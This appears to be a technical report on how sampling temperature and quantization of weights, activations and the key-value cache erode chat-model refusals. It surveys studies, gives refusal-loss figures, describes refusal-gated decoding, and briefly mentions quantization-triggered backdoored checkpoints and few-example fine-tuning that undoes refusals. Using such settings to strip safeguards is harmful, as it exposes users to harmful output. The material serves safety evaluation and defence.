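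The Llama-based models always fulfilled more instructions on average at temperature 0.7 than under greedy decoding. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. Even for Llama, the ranges across the five training seeds overlapped considerably between the two settings, and Fraser and colleagues point out that someone who had trained only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion. For example, Llama models trained for four passes on one dataset fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the instructions at 0.7, depending on the seed.

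These results suggest that moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.7 changes the average modestly, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. They come from small models, some with badly weakened refusals, so Fernhill can't use them to predict whether its own 2% will rise.

### Refusals lost at high temperature

By 2024, researchers had shown that changing only the decoding settings could make openly available chat models fulfil requests they normally refused. Howard and colleagues measured how many refusals remain when an operator raises the temperature, up to 2.0, to get more varied text for uses such as fiction.

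The study tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, of which 1,300 called for a refusal and 1,350 for an answer. It first generated a greedy reply from each model to every prompt and set aside the prompts that model refused. It then drew ten replies to each prompt at temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with a limit of 128 tokens. Three judge models voted on whether each reply was a refusal, and a separate detector picked out degenerate text.

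When models refused a prompt under greedy decoding, the reply sampled at temperature 2.0 was still a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time, averaged over models and datasets. The lowest rate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak prompts. The remaining 8.1% counts degenerate replies as well as compliant ones. The greedy refusals included refusals of harmless prompts, so some of the lost refusals were unnecessary.

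Howard and colleagues found that 14.5–38.2% of the prompts a model had refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. At temperature 1.0, which many services use, the range was already 3.2–17.2%. A non-refusal isn't necessarily harmful, since it can be an answer to a harmless question or an evasive reply that never quite declines.

Raising the temperature changed how the model worded its refusals more than whether it refused. When Qwen2.5-7B sampled replies to harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding, the share that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1.0 to 47.3% at 2.0. Coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. An evaluator who detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would greatly overestimate the drop in refusals.

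### How refusal-gated decoding works

Howard and colleagues designed a generation procedure that keeps the refusals produced by greedy decoding and samples everything else. It relies on refusals tending to start with similar words. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of one set of 100 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I".

Before deployment, the operator assembles a list of refusal openings for the model. The list combines known phrases with openings found in the model's own replies to training prompts. The researchers kept a new opening only if at least 98% of the replies that began with it were refusals. For each request, the service then does the following:

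1. It processes the prompt and stores the intermediate values, so that it can return to this point cheaply.
2. It generates up to three tokens greedily. After each one it checks whether the text could still grow into an opening on the list, or already begins with one. "I" passes because "I cannot" is on the list.
3. If the text fails the check, the service throws these tokens away, goes back to the stored prompt and samples a reply at the high temperature.
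4. If the text passes, greedy decoding continues. The service returns the greedy reply if it still matches when it ends or reaches the length limit. If it stops matching earlier, the service discards it and samples as in step 3.

The service discards the trial tokens, so the reply to any prompt that fails the check is sampled from the same distribution as it would be without the method. The check added 2.2–4.3% to the typical response time for prompts that the models didn't refuse.

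With the method, 98.3% of greedy refusals remained refusals at temperature 2.0, and the share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to 1.5–11.9%. Most of the remaining failures came from refusals that the list didn't recognize. The check did worst on Qwen2.5-7B, where it missed 20.3% of greedy refusals, compared with 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the missed Qwen refusals deflected the request without any of the usual phrases, and about a fifth of those became something other than a refusal when the service sampled.

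The method also makes a greedy test more informative about the service. Fernhill's model fulfilled 8 of 400 harmful requests under greedy decoding. If the other 392 replies were all refusals that the check recognizes, a service with the same weights would return those refusals at any temperature, and its compliance rate on the 400 prompts couldn't exceed 2%. If the check missed 5% of the refusals, the service would sample replies to about 20 more prompts, and the limit would rise to 7%. Rounding differences can occasionally change the greedy reply itself, so even this limit isn't guaranteed. The method also doesn't address the 8 requests that the model already fulfils.

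### Movement in the other direction

If a measure includes only prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding, the refusal rate starts at 100% by definition, so sampling can lower it but not raise it. The measure excludes prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding but refuses in some samples.

Howard and colleagues don't count such prompts directly, but they report net refusal rates on the prompts that call for refusal. Across seven models and three datasets, the refusal rate was lower at temperature 2.0 than under greedy decoding in 18 of the 21 combinations, higher in two and unchanged in one. The larger of the two increases, from 83.5% to 85.1%, was for Gemma-4-E2B on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe prompts with harmless lookalikes.

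Their other results show that sampling turned some non-refusals into refusals even where the overall refusal rate fell. On the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.7% with greedy decoding and 75.7% with refusal-gated decoding at temperature 2.0. Refusal-gated decoding can't add refusals on prompts that the model already refused greedily, so the extra 2 points must come from the other prompts. Ordinary sampling works almost identically on those other prompts, but its overall refusal rate was 71.9%, so it must have gained about 2 points there and lost nearly 4 points of greedy refusals.

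At temperature 2.0, most models still lost more refusals than they gained. But the 8.1% loss figure overstates how much less often these models refuse. Llama's refusal rate on those prompts fell by a net 1.8 points.

### The average, the flip rate and the chance of any failure

Larsen found the lowest compliance at the highest temperature, and Howard and colleagues found that high temperature erodes refusals. Their models, truncation settings and temperatures differ, but they also measured different things. Let p_i be the probability that one reply to prompt i complies. Over a set of prompts, three quantities matter:

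- the average compliance rate, which is the mean of p_i;
- the flip rate in k replies, which is the mean of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k − p_i^k if there are only two labels;
- the chance of any failure in k replies, which is the mean of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

At temperature 1, a model tested on 100 prompts might comply with ten of them 70% of the time, comply with another twenty 5% of the time, and always refuse the remaining seventy. If a single choice between two tokens determines whether each reply complies, then under greedy decoding the model will always comply with the first ten and always refuse the other ninety.

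| Measure | Greedy decoding | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance rate | 10% | 8% |
| Prompts that flip in five replies | 0% | 12.8% |
| Prompts with any compliance in ten replies | 10% | 18.0% |

Sampling makes this model safer on average, less consistent, and easier to break by asking repeatedly. All three are true of the same policy.

The chance of at least one failure also shows how unevenly failures are spread across prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 2.0, about 6.2% of the sampled replies to harmful prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had that same probability of failure, 47% of them would fail at least once in ten samples, but Howard and colleagues measured 25.1% on nearly the same set of prompts. Failures are therefore concentrated in a minority of prompts, and an evaluator can learn more from finding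 those prompts than from estimating the average more precisely.

Larsen found that among the 454 pairs of a model and a prompt with at least one compliant reply in 20, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was 2. A model that takes two attempts on average complies about half the time, so for many of these pairs compliance wasn't rare. The median excludes the other 3,050 pairs, for which none of the 20 replies complied.

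Fernhill's 5% ceiling limits the average failure rate, which is enough if each tenant asks only once. If the assistant has a "regenerate" button, a determined user can easily get ten replies, so Fernhill also needs a ceiling on the chance that at least one of them fails.

### Where users can still set the temperature

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set its temperature freely. The large commercial services have been withdrawing the option.

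Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. Google has deprecated the same three settings, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These two models ignore any value a developer sends, and Google announced that later generations would return an error. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 already rejected any temperature other than the default of 1, according to an error message quoted in a user's post in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*. GPT-5.4 later accepted a temperature, but only with reasoning switched off.

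For a safety evaluator, an error message is better than a silently ignored setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature setting, so an evaluation program that requests temperature 0 gets a reply and wrongly records the test as greedy. The same can happen through a router. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 accepts requests that include a temperature, but the value has no effect.

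Fixed settings do help evaluators. Tests through the ordinary interface use the same sampling settings that users get, so an evaluator can't accidentally test with greedy decoding when the service samples. However, the evaluator may not know the temperature or notice if the provider changes it. In that case, the sampling line of the record should read "set by the provider" and give the date of the test.

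## Quantization: what happens to refusals when weights and caches are rounded

Fernhill tested a 16-bit model and deployed a 4-bit build of it. The 4-bit build needs little more than a quarter of the memory, so it runs on cheaper hardware, but rounding slightly changes almost every weight. Some 4-bit builds refuse about as often as the original model, while others comply with most of the requests the original refused.

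### Rounding to a grid

Quantization replaces each weight with a nearby value on a grid. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. A simple four-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and multiplies them by a scale. For the weights 0.70, −0.26, 0.14 and 0.03, the scale is the largest absolute value divided by 7, which is 0.1. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and 0. The file stores these whole numbers and the scale, and the engine multiplies them to get 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.

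Suppose the first weight is 2.80 instead of 0.70. The scale becomes 0.4, and the other three weights become −0.4, 0 and 0. Because one large weight can make smaller ones round to zero, quantization tools give each group of weights its own scale. With groups of 128 weights and 16-bit scales, a 4-bit build uses 4.125 bits per weight. Smaller groups make the rounding more accurate but need more scales.

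Some formats also store an offset, so that the grid runs from the smallest value in the group to the largest. With b bits, the distance between grid points is then

(max − min) / (2^b − 1).

For the original four weights, this is 0.96/15, or 0.064, which is finer than the 0.1 of the symmetric grid.

### How tools choose the rounded values

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, rounds each weight separately. Other methods try to preserve a layer's output, which is a weighted sum of its inputs.

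GPTQ rounds the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to offset each error. Suppose all four inputs always equal 1. The original output is 0.61, and round-to-nearest gives 0.5. GPTQ rounds −0.26 to −0.3, which lowers the output by 0.04, so it adds 0.02 to each of the two remaining weights. The third weight is now 0.16 and rounds to 0.2. This raises the output by 0.04, so GPTQ subtracts 0.04 from the last weight, which then rounds to 0. The final output is 0.6. Real inputs vary, so GPTQ runs sample text through the model to measure how much one weight can compensate for another.

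AWQ reduces the rounding error in weights that multiply large inputs. If the third input is usually 10, rounding its weight from 0.14 to 0.1 changes the output by 0.4. AWQ can double that weight before rounding and halve its input, which leaves their product unchanged. The doubled weight, 0.28, rounds to 0.3. This has the same effect as a weight of 0.15 on the original input, so the output error falls to 0.1. AWQ also uses sample text to find out which inputs tend to be large.

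The k-quant formats belong to llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers and stores models in GGUF files. The 4-bit format, Q4_K, splits each group of 256 weights into eight blocks of 32. Each block has a scale and an offset, both rounded to 6 bits, and two 16-bit numbers shared by all eight blocks convert these back to their real size, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. llama.cpp tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest rounding error. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the number gives the main bit width, and the last letter shows how much of the model is kept at higher precision ("S" for small, "M" for medium).

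None of these procedures checks whether the model still refuses anything. GPTQ and AWQ limit the error on their sample text, and if that text contains no harmful requests, the error on such requests may be larger.

### Weights, activations and the cache

An operator can round three kinds of numbers. The weights stay the same for every user, so a tool rounds them once. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes for each input. Rounding them as well lets the chip multiply low-precision numbers directly, but a few activations are often far larger than the rest and stretch the grid, as the 2.80 did above. Static methods use sample text to fix the activation scale in advance, while dynamic methods compute it from each input.

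The third kind is the key-value cache, the stored values for earlier tokens. Errors in the cache depend on the conversation and affect every later token.

### Builds that pass a quality check and lose refusals

Operators often compare a quantized model's general quality with the original's and skip the safety test if the two are close. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, audited this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format. The six models were Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. The formats included llama.cpp formats from the 8-bit Q8_0 down to the 2-bit Q2_K, and 11 of the combinations used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ.

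Kadadekar compared each build with a baseline, which was the 16-bit original or, if there was none, the most precise version tested. The quality measures included BERTScore, which rates how close a reply's meaning is to a reference answer. Kadadekar flagged a build as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds qualified, with refusal rates 12 to 68 points below their baselines. A tenth, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, did not qualify because its quality fell slightly more than the limit.

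| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
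| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Llama-3.2-1B's quality score rose by more than 8 points under both AWQ and GPTQ while most of its refusals disappeared, so an operator who looked only at quality would have picked these builds over the original. The failures of the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B were easier to catch because quality fell along with refusals. Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across the builds of each model. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation for some models and a negative one for others.

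The llama.cpp formats did much better at 5 bits and above. With Gemma 3 12B as the audit's main judge model, refusal rates changed by no more than 2.7 points at Q5_K_M, Q6_K and Q8_0. The largest change at Q4_K_M was also 2.7 points, although one of those six builds was rejected after the audit's other checks. The largest change was 8.2 points at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K. For Fernhill, Q5_K_M would be a better starting point than an untested AWQ or GPTQ build, but it would still need a safety test.

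The size of the losses depends on how refusals are labelled. The table uses the audit's direct refusal score. By Gemma's labels, no AWQ build changed by more than 56.8 points and no GPTQ build by more than 51.4, so the 68-point loss is smaller on that measure. Claude Sonnet 4 also relabelled 11,470 replies across the safety tests. It agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them, and all ten builds in the table kept their classification. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's errors, though two language models can make the same errors. One independent researcher ran the audit, without human labels, and the largest models tested have about 7 billion parameters.

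### Why other audits find small changes

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found much smaller effects. They tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. For 4-bit weights they used NF4, a format whose 16 values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. Across the eight models, refusals fell by an estimated 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6.

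Both audits include Llama-3.2-1B. Its refusal rate fell by more than 60 points under AWQ and GPTQ in Kadadekar's tests, but by only 0.4 points under NF4 in those of Abbas and colleagues, where the label changed on about 4 of the 520 prompts. All three formats use 4 bits. The audits used different prompt sets and refusal detectors, but Kadadekar also found little change in this model at Q4_K_M. How a tool rounds the weights therefore seems to matter more here than the number of bits.

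Some models also changed much more than the average. SmolLM2-1.7B refused 18.5 percentage points less often under NF4. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the eight models' average refusal rate rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but Qwen2.5-0.5B refused 22.4 points more often and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 15.2 points less often.

Scoring can create differences of its own. Suppose a detector finds a share s of the real refusals and correctly rejects a share c of all other replies. If the true refusal rate is π, the detector measures

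m = s·π + (1 − c)·(1 − π).

If s and c stay the same after quantization, a detector that is better than chance can shrink a real change but can't create or reverse one. But quantization may change how a model words its refusals, which could change how many of them the detector finds. Suppose the true refusal rate is 80% before and after, and the detector never mistakes other replies for refusals. If it finds 90% of the original model's refusals but only 70% of the quantized build's, the measured rate falls from 72% to 56%.

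Abbas and colleagues' first keyword detector missed refusals from one model family because the replies used curly apostrophes and the keyword list used straight ones. It also checked only the first 200 characters of each reply. With a corrected detector, they measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. They then adjusted this figure using replies that two people had labelled by hand, which gave the 3.6-point estimate. The adjustment assumes that the detector makes the same kinds of error at both precisions, and the labelled sample was too small to confirm this.

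Results for larger models are mixed too. Abbas and colleagues cite Hong et al. (2024), who found moderate quantization of large models mostly harmless, and Prasad and Pal (2026), who found that standard 4-bit quantization hardly affected most models' safety and that temperature mattered more. Kaya notes that even the direction of the effect varies across the published audits, depending on the model and method.

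When activations are rounded too, whether a user gets a refusal can depend on who else is using the service at that moment. Abbas and colleagues also tested LLM.int8(), which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. When they shuffled the 520 requests so that different requests shared a batch, SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal label changed on 35 of them, compared with one at 16 bits. Rounding the activations turns tiny numerical differences between batches into different replies. The overall refusal rate stayed about the same.

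### When quantization includes training

Some methods train the model during or after rounding to recover lost quality. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three such methods with AWQ on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. AQLM fine-tunes the model after compressing it. LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating the rounding. QLoRA keeps the rounded weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Each method used one of three sets of ten examples: ordinary conversations, harmful requests with harmful answers, or harmless-looking instructions with answers that encourage the model to comply with anything.

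Before quantization, Llama-2 fulfilled 0.3% of the harmful requests. The table shows its compliance rate after training on the ordinary conversations.

| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% |

Going from 8 bits to 4 added less than 2 points in each case. This suggests that most of the damage came from the training, even though the examples were harmless, because damage from rounding should be much worse at 4 bits. With either of the other two sets, the 4-bit builds fulfilled 71% to 85% of the requests. Those examples came from AdvBench, which also supplied the test, so the training closely matched what the test measured. Even so, ten examples were enough to undo most of the model's refusals, and someone who downloads a finished build usually can't see which examples its maker used.

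The AWQ result needs a different baseline. AWQ doesn't train on examples, so Chen and colleagues tested it by changing the sampling settings instead, including a temperature of 0.95. The 4-bit build fulfilled 42.4% of requests and the 8-bit build 39.1%. The original Llama-2 fulfilled 29.8% under similar settings, so quantization added about 13 and 9 points, respectively. Comparing the 42.4% with the 0.3% measured under normal settings would attribute the effect of the sampling settings to AWQ.

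### Other languages and social bias

A safety test in English can miss damage that quantization causes in other languages. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested five quantization methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of their benchmarks, MultiJail, contains the same harmful requests in several languages. The table shows the share of replies that a judge labelled safe.

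| Model | Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AWQ | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPTQ | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |

GPTQ left Qwen's share of safe replies almost unchanged in English but lowered it by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. Llama's share fell by about half in both of those languages. The Llama build's accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test also dropped from 76.5% to 34.7%, so it may simply be a poor copy. The judge had a separate label for nonsensical or unrelated replies, so a lower share of safe replies doesn't always mean more harmful ones. The two dynamic 8-bit methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), stayed closer to the originals, with no loss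 above 4 points in any language.

Automatic scoring can make a broken model look harmful. Gemma-7B produced only invalid or irrelevant replies after quantization with SmoothQuant, a static method that rounds weights and activations to 8 bits. Yet on two English benchmarks, classifiers labeled every reply a successful attack.

Tests of social bias show a different problem, in which many answers change while the average stays the same. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized builds with their ten original models on 13 datasets. On two multiple-choice datasets, 13–14% of answers changed even where the overall bias score didn't change significantly. In a test with longer conversations, up to 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased. The classifier that labelled those replies overstated changes on some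 datasets, so the true share may be lower.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average and still affect particular groups. After GPTQ, Qwen 2.5 14B gave 14.1 points fewer biased answers about short people. After 4-bit round-to-nearest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B gave 18.6 points more biased answers about men. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. With 8-bit weights, about 2% of the overall bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9–13% for the four 4-bit methods. Answers that the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

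### Rounding the cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded only the key-value cache, not the weights. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and several sets of prompts, including AdvBench. A classifier labelled the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200. They checked quality with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

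With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B stopped refusing 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had refused with the original cache. Its perplexity rose only from 5.22 to 5.37, a ratio of 1.03, so a perplexity check would not have flagged the change. The 15.2% counts only lost refusals, but Mistral also gained some. It lost 50 refusals and gained 44, so its total fell from 328 to 322 of the 520 requests. The shift, or net change in the refusal rate, was only −1.2 points, but the churn, the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, was 18%. The average safety result therefore carried over to the rounded cache, even though many individual results changed.

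The next table compares refusals and perplexity for several models.

| Model | Cache | Refusal rate, original | Refusal rate, rounded | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4-bit | 98.8% | 99.0% | 1.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 63.1% | 61.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | 99.0% | 10.0% | 6,900 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3-bit | 91.9% | 74.6% | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3-bit | 93.1% | 96.3% | 4.8 |
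| Gemma-2-9B | 3-bit | 99.0% | 98.3% | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | 99.0% | 8.1% | 335 |

Yi-1.5-9B shows more clearly than Mistral that a model can lose refusals without a large rise in perplexity. Its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose by only about a quarter. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity nearly quintupled, yet it refused slightly more often. A safety check based on perplexity would therefore miss some losses and raise false alarms, although it would easily have caught the collapse of Qwen-2.5-7B, which could no longer predict ordinary text at all.

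An 8-bit cache changed none of the eleven models' refusal rates on AdvBench by more than 0.6 points. A 4-bit cache changed only Qwen-2.5-7B's rate by more than 5 points. Qwen's result depended heavily on the rounding method. Xu and colleagues' standard method gives each token's values one shared scale. KIVI, which gives each channel (each position in the key vectors) its own scale, kept Qwen's refusal rate at 85.8% with the same 4 bits. In tests of two models with up to 8,192 tokens of filler text, longer inputs didn't consistently increase the losses.

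These tests simulated rounding with an evenly spaced grid. Real services often use FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format whose grid points lie further apart for larger numbers. FP8 comes in two common versions. Between 1 and 2, the e5m2 version can represent only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, so rounding can change a number by up to about 11%. The e4m3 version has twice as many steps there but covers a smaller range of sizes.

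Xu and colleagues tested both versions on Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used serving program. The model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests with a 16-bit cache, 93 with e4m3, and 69 with e5m2. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the share of refusals lost under e5m2 runs from 22% to 40%. Even 22% is far above the 0.2% that the same model lost with a simulated 8-bit cache that used evenly spaced values. Fernhill's record should therefore name the exact number format, because "8-bit cache" is too vague.

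### Models released at low precision

These studies all concern rounding applied to a finished model, but some developers release large models in low precision from the start. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, came out in 2025 with most of their weights already in a 4-bit format. If the developer ran its safety tests on the released file, an operator who runs that file unchanged is using the same weights that were tested. That is no longer true if a host converts the file to another format, and the tests may not cover a host that rounds the cache.

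Kaya notes that an attacker can also deliberately build a checkpoint that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

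## Why quantized copies of the same model differ, and what predicts a change

Llama-3.2-1B lost most of its refusals when quantized with AWQ or GPTQ but almost none with NF4, though all three formats use 4 bits. Refusals may be so fragile that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding pushes a given model in the same direction, in which case Fernhill could learn from one 4-bit build how the others will behave. Or the effect may depend on the pattern of rounding errors, which differs between tools, in which case Fernhill has to test each build.

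Kaya designed a study in November 2026 to tell these explanations apart. Kaya used mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers, to round the weights of three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but in a private code repository rather than a public registry.

Each model also had an 8-bit build, as an example of a nearly harmless change. In one test, the 8-bit builds changed the judge's label on 3–10% of prompts, but the labels changed in both directions and the overall rates hardly moved. Kaya therefore judged the 4-bit builds by the net change in a rate.

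### Two shifts in opposite directions

On 400 held-out jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate fell from 45.0% in the original to 34.8% in the 4-bit build (95% interval for the drop: 6.2 to 14.0 points). The 4-bit build stopped complying with 54 prompts that the original had complied with, and started complying with 13 that it had not. The 8-bit build showed no significant change.

The 4-bit build complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% against 9.5%. Its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests stayed about the same. The build seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts in that style, not better at recognizing harm. The 5.7-point rise comes from an unplanned comparison on 210 prompts, so it is weaker evidence than the drop in compliance.

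Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test, where the model continued a reply that had already begun to comply. Based on the judge's labels, the share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Based on Kaya's hand labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. This build showed no significant change on the 400 jailbreak prompts, where the model wrote its reply from the start.

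Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test. On an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit build had complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the 400 held-out prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama's drop also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3. An operator who picks the most alarming result from a first round of tests should expect the effect to shrink and should confirm it on new prompts.

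### Imitating the rounding error

Rounding a table of weights W to Q(W) introduces an error E = Q(W) − W. Kaya built 16-bit models that carried altered versions of this error. One reversed its sign, giving W − E. Three shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced them with random Gaussian noise that matched their overall size in each row. One used half the real error, and another used twice the real error. The table gives each build's shift in percentage points.

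| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Error shuffled (three draws) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise (three draws) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

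A little calculus explains why these controls are informative. If a rate changes smoothly with the weights, adding a small error a·E changes it by roughly

a · Σ_i g_i · E_i,

where g_i is the rate's sensitivity to weight i. Reversing the error reverses the sum, and doubling it doubles the sum. Random errors give positive and negative terms that tend to cancel, so many random draws should average near zero, although any single draw can land on either side. A model that reacted to every disturbance in the same way would show none of this. Its rate would move in the same direction under E, under −E and under noise.

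The results mostly follow the formula. The shift grows almost in a straight line from the reversed error to the doubled one in both models. The six random draws average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero, and the real builds differ from those averages by 5.8 and 9.1 points. Under Kaya's decision rule, these differences attribute both shifts to the specific rounding error.

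The six random draws Kaya used as controls are good evidence that the direction of the shift depends on the particular error, but they don't show that rounding errors do more damage than random noise of the same size. Kaya's intervals account for chance in the choice of test prompts, but six draws give little information about how widely random disturbances vary. If the real error were another random draw, it would produce the largest drop among the seven builds one time in seven. Kaya also ran all six draws only where the real build had already shown a shift, which makes an extreme result more likely.

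Llama may also tend to comply less when quantized, whatever the rounding error. Averaging the shifts under the real and reversed errors cancels the part that changes sign and leaves −3.3 points, about a third of the total. The three shuffled builds average −4.8 points. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, lowered compliance by 16.0 points, even though its rounding error in Llama is almost unrelated to the default build's (cosine similarity of 0.07, where 0 means no relation). Two unrelated errors can both lower compliance by chance, so this result is only suggestive.

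Models may also differ in how much alterations affect them. Four altered builds of Qwen3-4B all stayed within 1.1 points of the original when continuing a harmful reply.

### Bits per weight, likelihood and ability

An operator would like to find the risky builds without safety-testing each one. The easiest clue to get is the number of bits per weight, which anyone can read from the file. Another is likelihood loss, which Kaya measured as the drop, in nats per token, in the log-probability each build gave to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts.

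| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B: loss | Qwen2.5-3B: shift | Llama-3.2-3B: loss | Llama-3.2-3B: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |

At 8 bits, no build changed any rate significantly after correction, so a high bit count is mildly reassuring. Around 4 bits, bit count predicts little. AWQ and the default build are the same size, but only the default changed Llama's behavior. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M and a smaller-group version of the default both use 5.00 bits per weight. Q4_K_M had no significant effect on Qwen2.5-3B, while the smaller-group build raised harmful continuations by 4.1 points. Bit count also predicted little in this range in Kadadekar's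 51-build audit.

Likelihood loss does not predict behavior changes any better. Qwen2.5-3B lost the most likelihood under MXFP4, but its harmful continuations did not change. Llama lost the least likelihood of the three models at 4 bits, but had the largest shift on the jailbreak prompts. The Llama build with half the real error lost only 0.005 nats per token, probably too little for a perplexity check to detect, but it already complied 5.8 points less often.

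Kaya ran no ability benchmarks, but quality scores did not predict refusals in the audit. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner comparison in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B four times with the same tool, changing only the quantity the tool minimized, and tested each build on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The build with the smallest output error scored 57.2, the one with the best perplexity 58.0, and the one with the best general-knowledge score 57.5. The fourth build scored highest, at 60.1, and had the worst perplexity of the four.

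### Signals inside the model

Activations are long lists of numbers that can be treated as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. In many chat models, the activations for requests the model refuses lie further along one direction than those for requests it answers, and pushing activations back along this "refusal direction" suppresses refusals. If quantization weakens refusals by moving activations along this direction, an operator could measure the movement without generating or judging any replies.

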